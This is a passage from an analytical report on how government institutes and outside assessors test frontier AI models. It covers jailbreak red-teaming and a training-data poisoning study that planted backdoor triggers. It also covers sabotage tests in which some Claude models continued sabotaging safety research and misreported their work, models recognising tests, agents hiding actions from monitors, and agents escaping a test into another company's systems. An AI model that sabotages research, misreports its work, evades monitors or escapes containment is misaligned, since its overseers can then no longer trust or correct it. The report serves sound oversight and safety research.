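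All this gives the testers advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI acknowledged that the UK institute had found some failures that would be much harder to find from outside. The point is fair, though a company could use it to play down an embarrassing result. A weakness that took weeks of privileged access to find may not put the public in immediate danger, but it is still worth fixing because design details leak and attackers improve.

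The testers had less control over what counted as harm in the 2025 project than they'd had earlier. In 2024 the British team used its own private set of criminal requests, developed with advice from the Home office, the interior ministry. The 2025 project used the definition of biological misuse in OpenAI's policies. That is sensible for testing whether the company's safeguards enforce its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules cover everything a government would want blocked.

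### Finding, fixing and retesting

The companies reported results in very different amounts of detail.

| | OpenAI and the US center | OpenAI and the UK institute | Anthropic and both bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Security of ChatGPT agent | Biological safeguards | Classifiers against misuse |
| Weaknesses found | Two, which combined into one attack | More than a dozen detailed reports | A "range", with examples but no total |
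| Time to fix | Within one business day | Not given | Not given |
| Retesting | Not described | Repeated rounds of attack and repair | Attacks on successive versions |

The two flaws in ChatGPT agent could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The US center at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found that it could get past those protections by also manipulating the AI model, and the full attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional computer security, or only AI, would probably have missed the attack.

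Other figures about the same product come from different tests. VentureBeat reported 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The attempts came from 16 researchers with relevant doctorates in OpenAI's own testing network, not from either government. The 5,000 hours of safeguard testing that OpenAI mentions also cover other internal and external work. The repair time of one business day applies only to the US center's two flaws, not to the UK institute's reports.

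OpenAI said that it had "triaged" those reports, or sorted them by urgency, and that some had led to repairs, but it did not claim to have fixed everything in them. Engineers changed the product where harmful material could get in or out without passing through the monitors, corrected faults in how the system enforced its rules, and trained some classifiers further.

The numbers come from the company, whereas in 2024 the two governments wrote the reports themselves. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It gives no counts or repair times and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Even the institute's judgment that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger was made public by OpenAI.

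A fix needs retesting because it may be too narrow. If engineers train a classifier to recognize one way of disguising a harmful request, a slightly different disguise may still work. Anthropic ran into this problem with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole category of forbidden requests. It decided that blocking that one attack would not be enough and redesigned that part of its safeguards.

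The repair can also cause new problems. A stricter classifier will block more innocent questions from biology students, and if the company later loosens it, old attacks may work again. Companies therefore run regression tests, repeating all the old attacks after every change. These tests are valuable and take little effort, but they can only catch attacks that somebody has already found. Finding new ones requires people or automated systems that are free to try other approaches.

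OpenAI and the UK institute did both kinds of work over several rounds. OpenAI wrote that by the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system. They also set off so many alarms while developing an attack that the company would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. That is an improvement, but it relies on bans, and someone with many accounts could keep going for longer. The institute worked with bans turned off, so its tests did not directly measure how well bans work.

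Government testing was not a condition for release. OpenAI described the biological work as continuing improvement not tied to any one launch, and neither company described a release that had waited for a government's approval. The governments had influence because they found faults that the engineers agreed were worth fixing.

### The record from December 2025 to late 2026

The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

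The same report contains good evidence that safeguards were improving. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the first. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It credited extra layers of protection, such as OpenAI's training methods and Anthropic's classifiers. This evidence supports the claims the companies made three months earlier better than anything in their own posts.

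Progress was uneven, however. Safeguards against biological misuse were among the strongest, and the same model's safeguards could be much easier to bypass on other subjects. Simple, widely available attacks worked against some recent systems. More capable models were hardly more resistant than weaker ones, which suggests that protection depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

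The institute did not name the two systems it compared, so a hospital choosing between AI products could learn from its report that some were far safer than others, but not which ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, names the four leading models it covers. FAR.AI tested them under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for much less.

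The UK institute, which depends on the companies for early access, has been more discreet. Since September 2025, no title or summary in its index of posts has named a company's model whose misuse safeguards the institute had broken, though it has published reports on what named models can do and how they behave. Findings about the safeguards of particular models appear mostly in the companies' system cards.

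Those cards show that the testing continued. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI gave both government bodies a version that it called representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. The US center used the first version for much of its hacking assessment and switched to the second when the first refused. The UK institute tested hacking ability and also safeguards, which matter a great deal for a model this capable. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

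By the summer of 2026, much of the search for jailbreaks was automated. In February, the UK institute introduced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to look for universal jailbreaks. The company said it reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts against it and tests again, and that the automated search would continue after release. The UK institute again tested the safeguards.

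OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though a user would also face other layers of protection. OpenAI credited new training methods and a program of internal and external attacks and repairs. It also had a new reason to strengthen the protections, which were now meant to stop harmful actions the model might take by itself as well as those a user might request.

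### What a clean result proves

Testing can prove that a safeguard can fail, but not that it will always hold, because testers can try only a minute share of what a user might type. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, and good testers look for types of attack instead of trying sentences at random. But they can search only for the types they have thought of, and researchers keep finding new ones. The UK institute, for example, introduced its automated technique in February 2026, five months after the companies described their successes.

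A simple calculation shows how little a short test can establish. Suppose a company gives three testers four working days with a new system. At eight hours a day, they have 96 hours of expert work between them. Suppose the system has a universal jailbreak that would take an expert 200 hours to find on average, and that the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability that the testers find nothing is then

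e<sup>−96/200</sup> ≈ 0.62.

The system would come through the test clean 62% of the time, even though it can be broken.

Now take an official who was 90% sure before the test that the system had such a jailbreak. Given that the institute had found one in every system, this would not be unduly pessimistic. After a clean result the official should still be about 85% sure:

(0.9 × 0.62) / (0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.85.

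The test has cost the company four days and has barely changed what anyone should believe.

Over 20 business days, near the long end of the range Charnock and colleagues describe for outside evaluations, the same three people would have 480 hours and would miss the jailbreak only 9% of the time. If they found nothing, the official's confidence that it exists should fall to about 45%.

The public has even more time. If 10,000 people each spend an hour attacking the released system, and each is a tenth as effective as an expert, together they do the equivalent of 1,000 expert hours of work. The chance that none of them succeeds is less than 1%.

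The first few days of testing are usually the least productive, because testers spend them getting the system to work and understanding its defenses. A very short test is therefore even weaker than the calculation suggests. But testers who can see the classifiers' scores get more out of each hour than an outsider would.

A test that finds no jailbreak is still informative if the testers report how much effort they spent. In the example, if the average time to find a jailbreak were 32 hours or less, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one, so the testers can say with some confidence that the average is longer than 32 hours. FAR.AI reported its result for GPT-5.6 Sol in this form, as a failure to break the model below a certain cost. A system card that mentions only that a government tested the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak omits the number of hours spent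 testing, which is the figure a reader needs most.

### Earlier snapshots and released versions

The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received for testing differed greatly from the released model. It lacked some of the protections planned for the release, and it had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults but warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. They made no claims about any other version of o1.

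A snapshot's success on a test is better evidence about the released model than a failure is. If a snapshot can hack into a simulated network, the released model probably can too, since companies rarely train abilities away by accident. But a snapshot may fail because of a fault that the company later repairs, as could easily have happened with o1.

US AISI and UK AISI tried the same attacks on two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four months apart. One attack, developed against the older version, worked on nearly every request to that version. On the newer version, its first-attempt success rate fell to 78%, but with five attempts it worked on almost every request. A second attack's first-attempt success rate rose from 25% on the older version to 36% on the newer one. A third attack, given 20 attempts per request, worked on 53% of requests to the older version and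 19% of requests to the newer one.

So a weakness in one version is a good reason to expect it in the next, though it may become more or less severe. Finding no weakness in one version is less reliable evidence that the next has none. The new version was more vulnerable to the second attack than the old one, and only testing could have shown this.

Much of the protection also comes from classifiers and account bans outside the model, which a company can change at any time without renaming the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it described the new safeguards against cyberattacks as deliberately cautious, said that they blocked some innocent users, and planned to reduce that burden over time. If it does, a government test from launch week will have covered safeguards that have since changed.

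The obvious remedy is to test the released version as well. The US center did this with ChatGPT agent. Early access helped it understand how the product worked, and it then attacked the version customers were using. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks from April 2 to 9, 2026, using two snapshots that differed slightly from the final model. It planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences.

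## Two papers the UK institute wrote with Anthropic

The UK institute has also worked with Anthropic on research that goes beyond testing safeguards. In October 2025 the two published a study of data poisoning with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Three of the study's 13 authors are Anthropic researchers. In April 2026 the UK institute reported on whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, but it presents that report as its own work, done on models that Anthropic supplied.

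### Poisoning a model's training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can write, so an attacker can plant documents that teach the model something its makers don't want. Researchers call this data poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally, and testers don't know the trigger, so ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor.

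In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to supply proportionally more poisoned documents.

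They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

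Each poisoned document opened with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A poisoned model should therefore write gibberish whenever it sees the trigger. To measure this, the team compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability assigned to token *i*,

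perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*).

If every token has a one in ten chance, the perplexity is 10. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection.

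The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poison's share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained at the same ratio, the share was 0.0035%. If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would need to plant about 155,000 such documents.

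Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects may roughly cancel. More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples.

They then tested whether the result held under different conditions. They took a published snapshot of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they put many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack required more of them in total, perhaps because the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate steps.

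The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The team poisoned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

### How far the poisoning result reaches

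The backdoors planted during pretraining made a model produce gibberish or German, which is not dangerous. The team chose these behaviors because it could measure them directly, before a model had learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues leave open whether it would take many more documents to plant a backdoor that made a coding agent weaken the security of one particular program. They did test a harmful backdoor in fine-tuning, but an attacker would have to infiltrate the contractors who produce the fine-tuning data, which is harder than putting up web pages.

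The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. Results from earlier studies are mixed, and in the Pythia experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

The other limit is the size of the models tested. The finding held as models grew by a factor of 22, but commercial developers train larger models on trillions of tokens, often with far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern would break down at that scale, but the figure of 250 could be different. The safer conclusion is that a developer can't rely on the volume of its training data for protection and should design its filters to catch a few hundred bad documents among billions.

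### Who did the work on poisoning

Readers can settle most questions about the paper's independence from its statement of who did what. The central hypothesis came from the public side, through experiments run by Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the UK institute. Javier Rando, who worked at Anthropic and at ETH Zurich, designed and ran the main and most expensive experiment, on 72 models, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of the UK institute did most of the Pythia and fine-tuning work. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of the institute, led the project, and Kirk led the writing.

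The team released no code or data, saying they might help attackers. Outsiders can still rebuild most of the study from its description, because the poisoned documents start from public text, and Pythia and Llama are free to download. Repeating the main experiment would be expensive, though. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one of the largest models needs 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That would take an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, some 14,000 hours at 40% of its top speed. The study trained nine models of this size, which would occupy 256 such chips for about three weeks. Most university departments couldn't afford that, though a national laboratory could.

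Like the position paper on chains of thought, the poisoning study needed no access to a secret model. Anthropic contributed skilled people and, presumably, computing power. The only commercial model the team poisoned belonged to OpenAI. The team did not examine Claude's training data or test how well Anthropic's filters would catch 250 planted documents.

### Testing whether Claude would sabotage safety research

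AI companies increasingly use their models to do research, including research on how to keep later models safe. A model could sabotage this work by weakening a safeguard, hiding a bug in a monitoring tool or, as the AI Security Institute has pointed out, poisoning the training data of its successors. Because the model would already be inside the company, the poisoned data wouldn't have to get past any filter on data from the web.

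The UK institute first looked for a tendency to sabotage in two released Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and in a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5, describes the results as initial evidence against such a tendency in the Opus 4.5 snapshot, based on a limited set of scenarios.

The institute then expanded the tests. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for four later Claude models, two of them unreleased when Anthropic handed over the snapshots. In each of 297 scenarios, the model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out a whole task without human help. The scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatened the model's own continued operation. Other AI models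 graded the records of the model's actions, and people reviewed the grades.

The institute used two kinds of test. In the unprompted test, it gave the model an ordinary research task and watched for sabotage. In the continuation test, it gave the model a work history, written by another model, in which the tested model appeared to have already started sabotaging the research. The institute cut these histories off at various points, and the tested model could then expose and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

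| Model | Version tested | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Pre-release snapshot | None found | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release snapshot | None found | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released model | None found | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Released model | None found | 4% |

The difference between 3% and 7% matters less than how often Mythos Preview presented its work misleadingly when it continued a sabotage attempt. When the attempt's history included reasoning about sabotage, it did this 65% of the time, compared with between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why. It could read the models' chains of thought and compare them with what the models told the user. A tester without that access would have missed the discrepancy.

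A continuation test is artificial, since it attributes words to the model that it didn't write. It has some practical relevance because companies do let one model take over a task from another, and the second model should detect that something is wrong. The institute also thinks a model that will continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in some situation the tests don't cover, though it calls that relationship unclear.

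The absence of unprompted sabotage is good news, but 297 scenarios can't rule out rare behavior. Suppose a model sabotages one research task in a thousand. If the testers ran each scenario once, the chance of seeing no sabotage would be 0.999<sup>297</sup>, or about 74%. Yet a company that gave the model 100,000 research tasks a year could expect about 100 acts of sabotage. Running each scenario several times would make the testers more likely to see sabotage, but adding new scenarios would help more, because the model may behave in much the same way each time it repeats a scenario.

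### Models that recognize a test

A harder problem is that all four models, when the institute asked them to, reliably distinguished its scenarios from records of actual use. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and a clean test record would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in actual use.

The earlier round had looked more encouraging. The institute had built its test environment on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and compared records from that environment with records of its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The models did barely better than chance at telling the two apart. But the institute had run ordinary tasks for that comparison, so the result showed that the environment looked real without showing whether a scenario about dangerous safety research would too. It is therefore hard to say how much of the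 change came from models getting better at telling tests from real use and how much came from the scenarios.

A model may recognize a test without writing that down, so reading its chain of thought can't rule out such awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, reports significant rates of this awareness, not always put into words. Anthropic also ran experiments that inhibited the model's internal representation of being tested. These experiments require access to the model's internals, which the institute does not report using in its sabotage tests.

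The same card, dated June 9, 2026, includes a later round of the institute's tests, on Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that in these tests Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but it doesn't give the underlying rates. A sevenfold rise from one in a thousand would still leave sabotage rare, while the same rise from the 7% that Mythos Preview showed in the continuation test would mean that Mythos 5 continued sabotage about half the time.

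Simula's researchers call Anthropic's presentation of this result the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence does, because the result appears with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. In the card's summary, Anthropic rates Mythos 5's behavior as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. It also assesses the overall risk from misalignment as very low. The summary's paragraph on alignment doesn't mention the institute's finding. Still, Anthropic did publish an unfavorable government result about its own product, which a voluntary arrangement doesn't oblige it to do.

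### Who did the work on sabotage

The sabotage question is part of the institute's wider program on how people might lose control of AI systems. The institute designed the scenarios, ran them and wrote the report, while Anthropic controlled the models. Outsiders can build similar tests for the released versions, using the detailed transcripts in the full report as a guide. They can't repeat the tests on the snapshots without Anthropic's permission, so they have to trust the institute's figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

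The institute wrote this paper alone, about something only it and Anthropic could see. Anthropic's staff co-wrote the poisoning study, but other scientists can check its result, at some expense. A company's name on a paper is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust it.

### What a government can study without a company

The institute's study of political persuasion shows what the institute can do when it needs no company's permission. It wrote the study with university researchers and no AI company, and *Science* published it in December 2025. The team had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk about politics with 19 models and measured how much their opinions changed. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, a finding developers would have little reason to publicize.

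The researchers could buy or download the models they studied, so no company could have stopped the study by withdrawing access. The same approach would not work for studying sabotage, because a company is most likely to use its newest models for safety research, and it may use them internally for months before anyone outside can buy them.

### Embedded assessors and their publication terms

In 2026 AI companies began to let outsiders work inside their offices, a practice known as embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March of that year, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

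The institute's sabotage study asked whether Claude would sabotage research in a simulated company, while METR asked whether Anthropic would notice real misbehavior. Either answer is of limited use without the other, and METR could only get its answer from inside Anthropic.

Embedded assessors write their own reports, but they aren't entirely free to decide what goes in them. Before most of them were embedded, METR (2026) warned in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI hadn't used that right to change any conclusion, and the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was about confidentiality. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

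The terms grew more contentious in the autumn. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Both were worried about losing trade secrets.

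Anthropic settled on better terms for METR later that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The main terms vary widely, even within one company:

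| Assessor | Subject | Control over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not reveal where |
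| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its new assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay can have as much effect as a deletion if the report concerns a model the company is about to release.

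The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring shows that a public report can leave out much of what the private one contains. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, another AI safety non-profit, gave OpenAI 61 pages and published only a summary. Among other things, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The review was clearly useful to OpenAI, which said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public had to rely on the company's assurance.

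Apollo's terms are better, since it may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But according to a rule Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Access to employees is limited as well. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that employees are the ones who tell outsiders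 what they are missing. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the criticism matches what others found in the published terms.

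Funding gives companies another kind of influence. Anthropic pays directly for the embedded work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A taxpayer-funded government institute has a clear advantage here.

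### Depth and the questions nobody asks

Working closely with a company allows deeper research. Without Anthropic, the institute could not have tested Mythos Preview before its release or compared the model's reasoning with its reports to users. The collaboration also produced unflattering results. The institute published the 65% figure, and the poisoning paper showed that the whole industry, including Anthropic, was relying on a comforting assumption. These findings are evidence against the view that a partnership inevitably turns a government body into a publicist.

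The more serious worry is that some studies never begin because the company would dislike them. Readers can't examine a dropped proposal the way they can check a published result against its evidence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that because developers hold the privileged information, they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what the public sees. They fear that embedded work will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. Two of the four, including Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, which is itself in the evaluation business, but their description fits the agreements of 2026 well.

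Both of the institute's papers partly fit this pattern. They deal with weaknesses of AI models in general or with a model's behavior in a simulation. Neither covers how Anthropic runs its business, such as whether its staff read the alarms its monitors raise or whether commercial pressure has shortened a safety test. The institute's scientists may have found other subjects more interesting or more tractable, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason.

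Independent authorship doesn't solve the problem either. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Meta's agreement with the academics in its 2020 election study gave them the final say over the text, but that kind of control applies only after someone has decided what to study.

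Fear of losing access can shape a report even when nobody invokes a rule. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated on site for six days over three visits and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. They edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged, as The Indian Express reports, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few evaluators acknowledge this so openly, and the UK institute has the same reason to be tactful.

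On balance the depth is worth having, because otherwise we would know only what the company chooses to report about unreleased models. It would be more useful if readers knew the limits of what the researchers were allowed to examine. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give evaluators its reasons whenever it refuses them information, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo has committed to listing in its reports the questions it could not assess. The UK institute could add such a list to its own papers with almost no extra work, and disclosing that a company had declined a question would reveal no trade secret.

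## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: tested, released, then suspended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The UK institute had partly broken the model's safeguards by then and was still attacking them. Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model because of a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. The model returned on July 1 with an improved classifier.

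Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved organizations that defend important software and infrastructure, and lifted its safeguards against hacking so they could use it for that work. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that normally passed any requests they detected about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could therefore use a version of what Anthropic called the strongest hacking model in the world, with the classifiers as the main barrier to its hacking capabilities.

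### What the institute found before the release

The institute tested early snapshots of Mythos 5 for hacking ability. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, the institute reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, as often as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. In a harder simulation with basic defenses such as antivirus software, it reached step 21 of 23, and no model has yet finished. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was already inside them. No people were defending the simulated networks, so the result may not apply to a company with an alert security team.

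The institute also attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards, using any methods it chose. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack by itself. The testers could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, and they were adapting the jailbreak to do this when Anthropic released the model.

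The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing window. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and it warned readers not to use the time it took as a measure of how Fable 5 compared with other models.

A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the contestants were attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. They also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the classifiers had blocked it. The institute got further in two or three days, so readers can learn little from the total hours of testing unless they also know who the testers were and what tools they had.

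Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but the institute's testers had hardly that much time before the model went on sale.

### What Anthropic did with the finding

The published documents do not describe any change Anthropic made before the release in response to the institute's jailbreak. The institute had tested the final launch version, and Anthropic wrote only that it planned to improve the safeguards over time and keep working with the institute. Anthropic also wrote that outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions, but did not say what result would have delayed this one.

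In its launch announcement, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. It argued that probably nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that its aim was to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them on a large scale. It had set the classifiers strictly enough that they blocked many harmless requests, and it required customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for attacks. By that standard, a jailbreak that takes specialists days to develop and works only some of the time may be tolerable. However, Anthropic both set that standard and judged that Fable 5 met it.

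The AI Security Institute's index lists no post devoted to the Fable 5 launch tests, so here too the public depends on the company's system card.

### The claim in the House of Lords

On June 16, while both models were offline, members of the House of Lords questioned a minister about the affair. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one peer's claim that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

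The central part of this is true. The institute had got around Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and Anthropic knew this but released the model anyway. "Regardless" is a little unfair, because Anthropic had published the finding and explained why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

The rest is doubtful. Anthropic had deliberately lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5, so the institute had none to get around. The system card contains no test by the institute of Fable 5's chemical or biological safeguards. The institute may have run one without publishing it, or the peer may have combined separate stories. In May the institute had said that it got AI systems in general to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Just after the launch, a well-known hacker of AI models known as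 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted information about chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The minister neither confirmed nor denied the claim. She said that the institute had tested both models before launch, that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on their defenses, and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own industries. Early access had given the government time to prepare others for the model. The minister did not suggest that anyone had tried to postpone its release.

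### The directive of June 12

Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon raised this with senior officials, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, among others. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and its main supplier of computing power, and it also competes with Anthropic. One person familiar with the discussions said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

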